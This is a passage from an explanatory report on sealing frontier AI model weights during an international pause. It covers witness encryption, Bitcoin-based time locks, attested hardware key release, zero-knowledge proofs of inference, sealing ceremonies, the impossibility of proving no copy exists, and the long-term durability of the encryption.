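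Cryptographers dispute whether any scheme can fully meet this definition. Tse, Vanjani and Vesely (2026), in *Praxis*, describe the main objection. Suppose someone who has a witness hides it inside a scrambled program that decrypts the file, then gives the program to an attacker. The attacker can read the file, but if the scrambling is good enough, no extractor can get the witness out. Under an assumption about such scrambling, it is therefore implausible that extractable encryption can stay secure against attackers who receive any kind of outside help.

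This attack isn't very worrying for a sealed model, because writing the program requires k signatures, and k signers could have opened the model anyway. But the objection still rules out the simplest general guarantee. A seal would have to rely on a proof of extractability in a restricted setting, and the parties would have to judge whether real attackers stay within that setting.

### Bitcoin as a calendar

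A witness can come from a large public computation that would run anyway, rather than from people who agree to sign. Jager (2015) proposed this, and *How to build time-lock encryption* (Liu, Jager and colleagues, 2015; journal version 2018) developed the idea with extractable witness encryption and Bitcoin.

Bitcoin's miners add blocks to a public chain. Each block contains the hash of the previous one and is valid only if its own hash falls below a target. Finding a valid block takes an enormous number of guesses. The rules adjust the target every 2,016 blocks so that the network finds a block about every ten minutes. At that rate, the network adds about 105,000 blocks in two years. A developer could encrypt K to the statement "there is a chain of 105,000 valid blocks that starts from today's latest block". Two years later, the witness would be the public chain, which anyone can download.

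Liu and colleagues emphasise that a weak computer could then decrypt at once, without contacting the sender or a trusted third party. With a time-lock puzzle, someone must run a fast solver for the whole period. Their scheme also replaces the long chain with a short proof that the chain is valid, so the encryption has to check only that proof.

Bitcoin is an irregular clock, though. *Send Message to the Future?* (Li, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2024) found that the average gap between blocks from July 2022 to July 2023 was about 9.8 minutes, but a gap of one minute was more than twice as likely as a gap of ten. This irregularity would be a serious fault in a seal meant to last an hour. Over the roughly 105,000 blocks of a two-year seal, the random variation mostly cancels out and would typically move the opening by only about two days. The shorter average matters more, because at 9.8 minutes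 a block instead of ten, the seal would open about two weeks early.

A bigger problem is that a chain of blocks doesn't prove when it was made. Bitcoin's rules set the mining difficulty from the times that miners write into their blocks. Computers on the network reject blocks dated too far in the future, but the check inside a ciphertext has no clock to compare the dates with. An attacker could build a private chain with false dates that make every block seem to have taken hours. The rules would then make blocks up to four times easier at each adjustment, and the attacker would soon be able to produce them with very little computation.

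The developer could prevent this by having the seal open after miners had done a fixed total amount of work, instead of after a number of blocks. If the miners' combined speed doubled after a year, a two-year seal would open six months early, just as a time-lock puzzle would. If many miners left, it would open late, and if Bitcoin collapsed it might never open.

To open a two-year seal in one year, an attacker would have to speed up the clock by adding as much computing power to the public chain as the entire network already has, which would be expensive and visible to everyone. An attacker working in secret would need twice the network's power. Li and colleagues warn that a malicious party can also shift the release of particular messages by briefly adding or withdrawing power, but this would hardly affect a long seal.

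The gap in the basic definition of witness encryption applies here too. A valid chain of any length exists as a string of bits before anyone mines it, so the statement is true from the start. Only extractable witness encryption would keep the weights sealed until someone mines the chain.

### When the witness is one signature

Witness encryption becomes cheap if the statement is always "there is a valid signature on this text". drand's timelock scheme already does this for signatures on round numbers, and the reason it works also explains the low cost. In the notation of the previous section, a signer with secret s and public key P = sG signs a text that hashes to the point H by publishing π = sH. Anyone can check the signature with the equation

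e(G, π) = e(P, H).

Now raise both sides to a secret power r:

e(rG, π) = e(P, H)^r.

drand's scheme uses these two values to lock and unlock the key. The equation that verifies the signature serves as the lock, which fits in a few hundred bytes.

Tse and colleagues list several practical schemes of this kind with security proofs, all limited to special sorts of statement, such as signatures. This limitation matters less for a pause than it seems to, because the important conditions have to be supplied as signatures anyway. If the parties encrypt to a committee's future signature on a sentence, as the previous section described, the signers judge whether the condition has been met. Unlike a cipher, they could weigh evidence, hear objections and take account of an extension, but any k of them could also sign a false sentence.

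A committee can also imitate general witness encryption. *Statement-Oblivious Threshold Witness Encryption* describes systems in which a committee decrypts a message when someone presents a valid witness, and proposes a version that also hides the statement the witness proves. The members check the witness with an ordinary program, so these systems can handle complicated conditions without exotic mathematics. But only the members' honesty ensures that they run the check. Hiding the statement seems of little use in a pause, because the parties would normally want to know what opens the model.

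### A lock the size of a film

General witness encryption would remove the committee, but until late 2026 it was far from practical. A series of failures that year showed that early adoption would have been risky. In February, *Implementable Witness Encryption from Arithmetic Affine Determinant Programs* (Soukhanov, Rebenko and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scheme intended for actual use. According to Tse and colleagues, its designers estimated that a ciphertext would occupy about 338 tebibytes, nearly 200 times the size of a two-terabyte model. The scheme's security rested on heuristic arguments rather than a proof.

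Six months later, three of the designers and a colleague broke it in *Breaking ADP-Based Witness Encryption* (El Gebali, Rebenko and colleagues, 2026). They took pairs of matrices from the public ciphertext, multiplied each pair in both orders and subtracted the results. For sparse circuits, the usual way of writing conditions in these schemes, the differences had much more structure than they should have. This let them recover the message without a witness, using elementary linear algebra. The same attack broke the 2020 scheme on which the new one was based. Jo (2026) attacked that older scheme separately in *Cryptanalysis of a Candidate Witness Encryption Scheme for Affine Determinant Programs*.

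Soukhanov has proposed a repair, but it can't protect a file that someone has already copied. A model sealed this way in February would have been readable in August to anyone with the ciphertext.

Tse and colleagues cite a 2025 scheme that came with a security proof, but anyone can compute the scheme's key from the statement and the ciphertext alone.

In September 2026 Hair and Sahai published the first general witness encryption scheme with an unconditional security proof in the generic group model. The model assumes that attackers use only a mathematical group's basic operations and gain nothing from how a computer represents its elements. An AI system, ChatGPT 6 Astra Ultra running in OpenAI's Codex, supplied the main ideas of the proof. The scheme was far too large to use. Tse and colleagues calculate that its basic version would take more than 118 exabytes to lock a 100-bit key for the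 sort of statement a seal would need.

*Praxis*, by Tse and colleagues, followed in November. For the same statement and security level, its ciphertext is 7.88 gibibytes, less than half a percent of the size of a two-terabyte model. Encrypting takes seconds on a laptop, as does decrypting for someone who already has the required proof.

#### How *Praxis* separates true from false

Hair and Sahai's central idea, which *Praxis* shares, is to rewrite the condition as equations whose unknowns are all 0 or 1, and then look at the table of all products of two unknowns. Each equation becomes a linear check on this table. If the unknowns solve the equations, every row is a multiple of a single row, so the table has rank one.

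False statements also have tables that pass the checks, but they are more complicated. Tse and colleagues give the example

w₁ × w₃ = 1 and w₂ × (w₁ + w₃) = 1.

The first equation forces w₁ and w₃ to be 1. The left side of the second equation must equal 1, but it is 0 if w₂ is 0 and 2 if w₂ is 1, so there is no solution. However, the average of 0 and 2 is 1, and the average of the two product tables passes every check. This averaged table has rank two, which shows that it doesn't come from a single assignment of values.

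The ciphertext hides the key behind a set of small secret integers. Someone who combines its parts using a table of rank one has only one unknown integer left to find, which takes about 700 million guesses. *Praxis* adds checks so that a false table must have rank at least four, unless the attacker can solve a separate problem that cryptographers believe is hard. An attacker without a witness must therefore find four integers at once, which takes about 2^101 operations by the best known method.

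Tse and colleagues prove that the scheme is extractable. If an attacker can correctly guess which of two messages a file contains 75% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance, the extractor recovers a witness about half the time. They also prove this in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, for a version of the scheme that derives the key slightly differently. People still have to read the Lean definitions to check that they describe the real scheme. Only the written paper covers how long it would take to turn an attack into a solution of the separate hard problem. The guarantee also depends on assumptions, above all that attackers can do no more with a real elliptic curve than the generic group model allows. The best known attack from outside the model takes about 2^103 operations, only about eight times the scheme's target of 2^100.

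#### A trapdoor in the setup

*Praxis* keeps its ciphertext the same size for every condition by always encrypting to the statement that a valid Groth16 proof of the condition exists. Groth16 is a widely used method of producing very short proofs that a program has run correctly. The condition can therefore be an ordinary program, written in a common language such as Rust, that checks several kinds of signature and a date.

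Valid Groth16 proofs exist as strings even for false claims, so the basic definition of witness encryption gives no protection here, and the seal's security depends entirely on extractability. Groth16 also requires a setup that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge a proof of any claim and decrypt every file locked under that setup, just as anyone who keeps p and q can open a time-lock puzzle.

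The parties could run the setup jointly, so that the secret is destroyed if at least one honest participant erases its part. They could also avoid Groth16 by encrypting directly to the equations that check their signatures, but the ciphertext would then grow with the number of equations.

*Praxis* makes the treaty example technically feasible, which it wasn't a few months earlier. The scheme would still be a poor choice as the only lock on a frontier model in December 2026, because it is a few weeks old and outsiders have had little time to attack it. Tse and colleagues used AI models to work out most of the details, and people looking for weaknesses can use the same models.

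### Hardware that checks the software

A protected chip can run a program that checks whether a release condition has been met. The chip encrypts its memory and blocks the rest of the machine, including the owner's operating system, from accessing it. The manufacturer also gives the chip a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement identifying the software it is running, a process called attestation.

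1. The owner loads the release program into the protected memory, and the chip computes a hash of it.
2. The program creates a fresh pair of encryption keys.
3. A key service that holds the sealing key sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The chip signs a report containing the program's hash, the version of the chip's firmware, the new public key and the random number.
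5. The key service checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash and the version with a policy, which is a list of what the parties have approved.
6. If everything matches, the service encrypts K with the new public key. Only the program inside the chip can decrypt it.

The approved program can check any condition a computer can check, such as whether it has k signatures or whether a date has passed. Unlike a cipher, it can also control how the weights are used after release. Anyone who decrypts a ciphertext of the weights has the weights, but a program on a protected chip can keep K and the model inside the chip and return only the model's answers. The parties could therefore allow safety testing during the pause without handing over the model. The program could also limit the number of queries, or stop unless it receives a new signed permission every day.

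Attestation identifies a program without showing that it is correct. If the approved code has a bug that leaks K, the chip's attestation will still be valid. The parties would need to inspect the source, compile it themselves and confirm that the resulting hash matches the attested one.

Before the release, the key service holds the sealing key, and attestation does not protect it there. The service's operator could ignore the policy and open the model. The parties could reduce this risk by dividing K among several services, each of which checks the chip's report independently. The chip would then need approval from k of them, and the services would form a committee whose members follow an automatic rule.

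#### Products on sale

Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds both offer commercial key services that can release a key only to attested code, and Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can run AI models in a protected mode and attest that they are doing so. Companies use these products to protect their data and models from the cloud provider or from customers. The customer who owns the key normally writes the release policy and can change it. This suits businesses, but it means the policy cannot keep the weights sealed against their owner.

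OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, the open standard from the first section, applies the same exchange to model weights, but here too the model's builder sets the conditions. A version for a pause would have to let the other parties set them and leave the builder without a working key. The more ambitious designs, such as chips that encrypt weights during training or tamper-proof modules for holding them, are still proposals.

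#### The owner has the chip

Protected chips have a poor record against determined attackers. *Time-lock encryption* mentions an Intel scheme that used the company's protected hardware, SGX, as a timer, and dismisses it because of SGX's history of security problems. Researchers have since shown several physical attacks on such chips, some with cheap equipment connected between the processor and its memory. Some of these attacks recovered the key that the chip uses to sign its reports. An attacker with that key can run any program on any computer and sign a valid report that identifies it as the approved program.

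Chip makers often exclude attackers with physical access from the protection they promise. This is reasonable for a bank renting computers in a guarded data centre, but in a pause the likely attacker is an AI developer that owns the data centre, employs hardware specialists and has two years to work undisturbed. The manufacturer can cancel a chip's stolen signing key once someone reports the theft, but a single successful request for K permanently ends the model's protection. The parties would therefore have to keep the chips under joint guard, or have the key service accept attestation reports only from particular chips in an inspected building.

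Even without a physical attack, several organisations could open the seal early or keep it shut.

| Trusted party | How it could open the model early | How it could keep the model shut |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Certify a fake chip, or leave a weakness that exposes signing keys | Cancel the chips' certificates or end support |
| Firmware signer | Sign an update that exposes protected memory | Issue a required update that the policy doesn't allow |
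| Policy author | Approve a program that reveals K | Approve no program |
| Key service | Hand over K without checking | Lose K or close down |
| Source of time | Report a date that hasn't arrived | Stop reporting the date |

The chip maker and the firmware signer are usually the same company, subject to the laws of one country. If that country takes part in the pause, its rivals may reasonably doubt that the company would refuse a secret government order. The parties could require reports from two chips made in different countries and release half of K to each chip. Both manufacturers would then have to cooperate to open the weights early, but the failure of either could block the release.

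A program on attested hardware can't easily verify the date because the owner controls the machine's surroundings. If it reads the computer's clock, it will accept whatever date the owner sets. If it queries a time server, it depends on the server and the connection. Li and colleagues list attacks on time servers among the threats to committees that release keys on a date. It is safer to require drand's signature for a round on or after the release date. The owner can delay the signature's delivery but can't get it early unless enough of drand's operators collude.

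The owner can also delay other messages, for example by disconnecting the network cable when the parties extend the pause and send the chip a notice. A program that opens the model unless it has received an extension would then open it on the original date. The program should instead require a signed message that includes the chip's latest random number and confirms that the pause has ended, so that the decision again rests with the people who hold the signing keys.

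## Proving what was sealed and that no other copy exists

Every lock described so far protects only the file that the developer puts behind it. Before relying on a seal, a rival would want proof that the file contains the frontier model and that no readable copy of the model or spare sealing key exists anywhere else. Cryptography can largely prove what the file contains, but it can't show that no other copy exists.

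### Committing to the weights

Publishing a hash of the weights commits the developer to one exact file. To make parts of the file checkable, the developer can split a two-terabyte file into two million blocks, hash each block, and keep hashing the results in pairs until one 32-byte value remains, the root of a Merkle tree. The developer can later prove that a block belongs to the file by revealing the block and 21 hashes from the tree.

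A commitment is more convincing if the developer made it before having a reason to lie. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for checking agreements between rival states, suggests requiring developers to register a commitment to every saved version of a model, during and after training, with at least one independent body. The sealed file would then have to match an existing entry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that AI chips could occasionally save a signed snapshot or hash of the weights held in their memory. It expects this feature to take one to five years to develop. Inspectors could rerun parts of the training and check that they produce the recorded weights.

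For a model that already exists without such a record, the parties need evidence about what the committed numbers can do.

### Proofs about a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. For a language model, the statement is usually "the weights behind this commitment produce this output from this prompt". The prover turns the model's calculation into equations between whole numbers and commits to the intermediate values. Random challenges then combine billions of equations into a few checks that a false value would almost certainly fail.

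An old method for checking matrix multiplication shows how verifying a result can take less computation than repeating the work. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed answer C, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes three million.

These proofs have improved quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Maverick appears to be the largest model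 with published proving times, although *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of a DeepSeek model.

| System | Parameters | What one proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | The next token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 seconds |

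The FlashProve time comes from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, once per model, and checking a proof takes about 17 seconds. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. That is a heavy burden for a company serving millions of customers, but the parties to a pause would need only a few hundred answers. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second in batches, so it could prove the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each in under an hour and a half. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements".

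The parties should write the questions after the developer commits, so the developer can't train a weak model on the answers. Good results would show the sealed model's minimum ability, but not that the developer has no better model. They could also easily understate what the sealed model can do, because a frontier model may need many thousands of tokens of reasoning to solve the hardest problems it can handle.

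The model in the proof also differs from the model the developer runs. Ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, whose rounded results can vary with the hardware and the order of operations. FlashProve and Sable instead use a version of the model that computes in whole numbers. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version chose a different next token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The parties could compare proved answers with records from before the pause, but they would have to accept an approximate match, which a closely related model might also achieve.

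*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) commits to the weights exactly as the provider uses them and checks random samples of the calculation, allowing for rounding. At the default settings, though, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass, and the main test used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. During a pause, it would probably be better to seal the whole-number version of the weights alongside the original, so that the proof applies to one of the sealed files.

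Some of the less compute-intensive methods would reveal part of the sealed weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* cuts proving time to milliseconds by opening a sampled path through the network, but each proof includes the weights on that path. Sable isn't zero-knowledge either, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak all of a closed model's weights.

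Proofs about training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, and a proof for the largest model took 131 seconds for a 512-token sample. At that rate, one machine would need about 8,000 years to cover a trillion training tokens, so the method is only practical for spot checks.

### From the model to the lock

A developer could commit to the right model, pass every test and then seal a file of noise instead. So the developer must also prove that the ciphertext C decrypts to the committed weights and that the lock contains the key K.

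Verifiable encryption lets someone prove a fact about an encrypted value without decrypting it. Camenisch and Damgård described a general method in 2000. In a simplified version for a sealing key K, the developer publishes P = g^K in a number system where nobody knows a practical way to compute K from P. The developer then repeats the following steps 40 times.

1. The developer picks a random number r, publishes g^r, and makes two locks, one containing r and the other r + K.
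2. The other parties toss a coin to choose a lock, and the developer reveals how it made that one.
3. The parties check that its contents match g^r or g^r × P.

For a toy example, let g = 2 and work modulo 23, where the powers of 2 repeat every 11 exponents. If K = 7 and r = 9, the developer publishes P = g^K = 13 and g^r = 6, then locks up r = 9 and r + K = 16, which reduces to 5 modulo 11. If the coin selects the second lock, the parties see 5 and check that 2^5 and 6 × 13 both equal 9 modulo 23.

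Each opened lock reveals either r or r + K, never both, so K stays secret. On the release date, opening the other lock from the same round reveals the missing number, and subtracting r from r + K gives K. To make the seal fail, a developer would need a bad lock in all 40 rounds and would have to guess every coin toss correctly, a chance of about one in a trillion.

*Timed Commitments and Applications* (Boneh and Naor, 2000) solved a related problem for time-lock puzzles. It considers two people who distrust each other and want to sign a contract. Each commits to a signature, and if one walks away, the other can recover the missing signature through a long computation. The problem was that a cheat could commit to a puzzle with a worthless answer, which the victim would discover only after solving it.

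In their scheme, the committer publishes the values after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on squarings. In the earlier toy puzzle, which repeatedly squares 2 modulo 253, these are 4, 16, 9 and 31. The committer then proves that each jump is correct without revealing the exponent. For the jump from 9 to 31, it proves that the same exponent turns 2 into 9 and 9 into 31. Since each jump doubles the distance, a puzzle of 2^55 squarings, about two years at 500 million a second, needs only 55 proofs. A solver can start from the checkpoint halfway along, so the committer must make the puzzle twice as long to get the same delay.

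To link K to the two terabytes of ciphertext, the proof has to cover every step of hashing and encrypting the weights. Solberg gives a time of 2.8 microseconds to prove one step of BLAKE3, a hash function that processes 64 bytes per step. Two terabytes require about 31 billion steps, so proving the hash of the weights would take one GPU about a day. Proving the encryption would add at least another day if the cipher took about as long. These estimates leave out the time needed to commit to the intermediate values, which Solberg hasn't measured, and to hide the weights. Even if the proof took a hundred times as much GPU time, an AI developer could afford it.

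### Sealing in front of witnesses

The parties could avoid most of this mathematics by watching the sealing. A ceremony might work as follows.

1. The developer brings the weights into a guarded room with no network connection, where each party has installed computers of its own.
2. The parties test the model on new questions and compare its answers with earlier records.
3. Each party's computer hashes the weights, and everyone compares the results.
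4. Each party supplies random numbers, which the sealing machine combines into ten keys. It uses them to make ten sealed copies of the model.
5. The parties choose nine copies at random, open them and check that they contain the committed weights. The tenth becomes the seal.
6. The parties destroy every drive and computer that handled the weights or the keys.

Encrypting ten copies at 17 minutes each would take about three hours. If one copy were bad, it would have a one in ten chance of becoming the seal, and making more copies would lower that chance.

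The developer would worry that another party's computer could be used to smuggle out the weights. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* addresses a similar fear. It assumes that neither side trusts chips made by the other, so each repeats the calculation on its own hardware in an isolated environment, and only a short message in an agreed format may leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in an earlier version of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a less physical check, in which protected chips confirm that the model under test is the one the developer trained or deployed. They warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states.

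A ceremony looks like the better choice for a first seal. It tests the model itself rather than a whole-number version of it, allows long answers, and uses only well-understood cryptography. But it convinces only people who trust the witnesses, whereas anyone can check a published proof years later.

### Why no message can prove that a copy is gone

If an employee had copied the weights to a disk the week before the ceremony, neither the ceremony nor the proofs would reveal it. The argument that the developer can't prove that no such disk exists has four steps.

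1. The developer could read the weights before sealing them, because it had to load them into chips to train and run the model.
2. Anyone who can read ordinary data can copy it, and copying leaves no trace in the original.
3. A developer that kept a copy knows everything that a developer without one knows. It can therefore send exactly the same hashes, signatures and proofs.
4. Since both could send the same messages, no message can tell the other parties which kind of developer they are dealing with.

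The same reasoning applies to a copy of K, the factors p and q of a time-lock puzzle, and a former committee member's share. Better cryptography won't remove the problem, because the argument holds for any message. But the argument doesn't cover physical evidence or weights that the developer never had in readable form.

### Keys made in hardware and proofs of erasure

A chip could generate the key K internally, encrypt the weights with it and never output it. If the chip is sound and attestation confirms what software it ran, the developer can't have secretly kept a copy of K. But the weights came from the developer's own servers, and the developer can use any unencrypted copy left there without the key.

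The developer might never hold a readable copy of the weights, but only if hardware protected them from the start of training, as in the model-locking proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues. That would make the first step of the argument false for future models but not existing ones, provided the developer couldn't extract the weights from chips in its own building.

A proof of secure erasure shows that a device no longer holds a copy of the weights. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory, then asks questions the device can answer only if it has stored all of that data. If it answers correctly, it has no room left for what it held before.

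*Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Karvelas and Kiayias, 2014) states that the prover must have limited space. A small sensor with a fixed memory may meet this condition, but an AI developer can buy another drive. Other researchers prevent a device from getting its answers from a distant helper by requiring replies faster than a signal could travel there and back. Even then, the proof covers only what is on the device now, not where the data went beforehand.

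Erasure proofs would still help with cleanup, because an honest developer could easily overlook some of the copies that training leaves behind. If inspectors had a complete list of a data centre's storage, they could have all of it overwritten and checked, leaving only the copies that someone had deliberately taken out of the building.

### Inspectors and insiders

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace verification technology that isn't ready. American arms control inspectors set a precedent by spending two decades outside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory, checking any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Weights are much harder to intercept because a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

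Full certainty may not be necessary. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes that a cheat wants to remain undetected and is deterred if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the cost of being caught, exceeds the expected gain. If a hidden model were worth $10 billion and discovery would cost $40 billion, a detection chance above 25% would be enough. The design relies on random checks of a data centre's work, which provide many chances to catch a persistent cheat. A hidden copy of the weights would provide fewer, because the copying happens once, perhaps before any inspector arrives, and a drive in storage does no computing that could be checked.

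The parties have only a slightly better chance of catching somebody who runs the copy. At four bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Monitoring large data centres could stop a developer from serving a hidden model to millions of people or training a successor on a large scale, but it probably wouldn't stop a small group from secretly using one for research or cyberattacks.

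People may be the best source of evidence about copies. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective and note that both have strong precedents. Some of the many employees with access to a frontier model would know about unrecorded copies. If each person who knew had an independent 5% chance of reporting them, the chance of at least one report would be 64% with 20 people but only 23% with five. Interviews would therefore be most likely to expose a company-wide deception, and least likely to expose copies kept by a few loyal insiders or made by an intelligence agency without the company's knowledge.

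### The quantum exception

The argument assumes that data can be copied, but the no-cloning theorem shows that nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2020) uses this to let the holder of a ciphertext prove that they have deleted it.

A quantum bit, or qubit, can store a 0 or a 1 in two ways, "upright" or "diagonal". Measuring it in the matching way gives the right answer, while measuring it in the other way gives a random answer and destroys the stored bit. In a simplified version of the scheme, the sender prepares a random mixture of both kinds, keeps secret which are which, and masks the message with the upright bits.

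To delete the message, the holder measures every qubit diagonally and sends back the results. This destroys the upright bits, and the message with them, but gives the correct diagonal bits, which the sender can check. A holder that had measured everything upright to save the message would have to guess the diagonal bits. If there were a hundred of them, the chance of guessing them all correctly would be one in 2^100. Once the sender has accepted the results, the holder can't recover the message even if it later learns the secret arrangement, and this guarantee doesn't rely on any computational problem being hard.

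Unruh had combined a similar idea with a time lock in *Revocable quantum timed-release encryption* (2014). The holder can open the message after a long computation, but until then it can return the quantum state and prove that it has lost access. Unruh notes that this is impossible with ordinary data, because the holder could keep a copy.

If the parties wanted to extend the pause, revocation would let each custodian return its lock before the opening date and prove that it could no longer open the model. Ordinary time locks don't allow this. Only the short sealing key would need quantum protection, but the custodians would have to preserve the quantum states for years, which no existing quantum memory can do.

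Neither scheme would expose a hidden copy of the weights. Both let a recipient prove that it has given up a ciphertext that someone else prepared. Here the developer prepares the ciphertext from weights that already exist on ordinary drives, and the no-cloning theorem doesn't stop anyone from copying those. A deletion certificate for the quantum ciphertext would be valid even if the original weights still existed.

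### What a seal adds when copies may exist

A seal is still useful if the developer is honest on the day of sealing. Once the developer has erased its working copies, a thief who breaks in a year later will find only ciphertext, as will new managers, a hostile buyer or a government that seizes the company. If the seal is sound, the other parties mainly have to trust the people who handled the weights up to the day of sealing, whereas with an ordinary vault they have to trust everyone who controls it for as long as the pause lasts.

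A developer that seals its model but keeps a copy gives up nothing. If two rivals seal their models and one secretly keeps a copy, the honest one loses the use of its model while the other can keep using its own in secret. Each side therefore has to use inspections, interviews and its own intelligence gathering to judge how much to rely on the other's seal.

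## How long the encryption can be trusted

Someone who steals a properly sealed model gets a file that looks like random data, but can keep it and try any attack discovered later.

### Why a sealed file is harder to protect than a connection

When cryptographers find a flaw in the encryption behind web traffic, browsers and servers can protect whatever they send afterwards by switching to a different method. The switch doesn't protect traffic that an attacker has already recorded and can keep until there is a way to decrypt it, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose, as Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. Most people have little to fear from it. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out in *The NSA's New Advisory on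 Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while few people will care by then if a stranger reads their shopping history.

Like the NSA's secrets, a sealed model may need to stay secret for a long time. A frontier model normally loses much of its value within a year or two because better ones replace it. During a pause nobody trains replacements, so the sealed model may still be among the most capable in the world when the seal opens. If the parties sealed it because it could help someone build biological weapons, a stolen encrypted copy might have to stay unreadable for decades.

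The usual defence against new attacks is to change algorithms quickly. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes a security executive who calls this "crypto-agility" the priority. The parties can't change the algorithm on a sealed file, because nobody has the key needed to re-encrypt it. They can still protect the copies they guard by encrypting the lock L a second time with a new method, without opening it, if someone keeps the new key until the release date. This takes a fraction of a second but doesn't protect copies of L that somebody has already taken, so the parties should guard the lock even when the scheme allows them to publish it.

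### The disclosures of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithms and are not publishing their methods. The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, "have always existed" and pose no immediate threat to the public. They also said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Those standards cover encryption and signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers by avoiding factoring and elliptic curves.

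The companies had already told the US government. On 2 December the NSA urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several methods that the government doesn't approve, but the NSA didn't say in it that anyone had broken or weakened them. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other government bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

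A day later NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing research Anthropic had reported. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this research seems to be Anthropic's published papers on lattices, not the private findings. The companies' own statement is therefore the main public evidence that the private findings leave the standards intact.

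Outsiders have tried to infer the rest. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA's list of methods to look for includes the popular 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA, and concluded that an attack had probably weakened curves of that size. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified a larger curve and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Schneier's unconfirmed report of a break in one common curve and his reminder that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. To them, it means that an attack beats the designers' claims, even if the attack is impractical. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company received a briefing,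 advised people to assume that the problem affects both RSA and elliptic curves.

For a sealed model, the cost of an attack may matter more than the choice of algorithm. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Such an attack would be too expensive to use against ordinary bank customers, but a state might pay for it to obtain a frontier model worth billions, and would need to break the encryption only once.

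### What a quantum computer would do

A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve schemes with an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994, which finds how soon a repeating sequence starts again. In the toy time-lock puzzle, the powers of 2 modulo 253 repeat every 110 exponents. A solver who knows this can replace the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 with 34, its remainder after division by 110, and compute 2^34 mod 253 = 71 without doing the ten squarings in turn. The shortcut works even if rivals generated the modulus n together and nobody ever knew its factors.

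Shor's algorithm also recovers the secret key from a drand network's public key, so an attacker could compute the signature for every future round. It breaks class groups too, since it can find the size of the group.

No such machine exists yet, but estimates of what it would need have fallen. Craig Gidney of Google calculated in 2025 that fewer than a million imperfect qubits could factor a 2,048-bit n in under a week. In 2019, he and a colleague had estimated that it would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) describes an order that gives US agencies until 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, to move their high-value assets to post-quantum cryptography. A two-year seal made in December 2026 would open before those deadlines, but a ten-year seal would open after them.

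Symmetric ciphers and hash functions have no known repeating structure of this kind. The best general quantum attack on them is Grover's search algorithm, which needs roughly the square root of the number of guesses an ordinary search needs. For AES-256 that is about 2^128 successive steps, or about 10^22 years at a billion steps a second. Splitting the work among a million machines would make Grover's algorithm only a thousand times faster, compared with a million times for an ordinary search.

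### Lattices and Anthropic's attack

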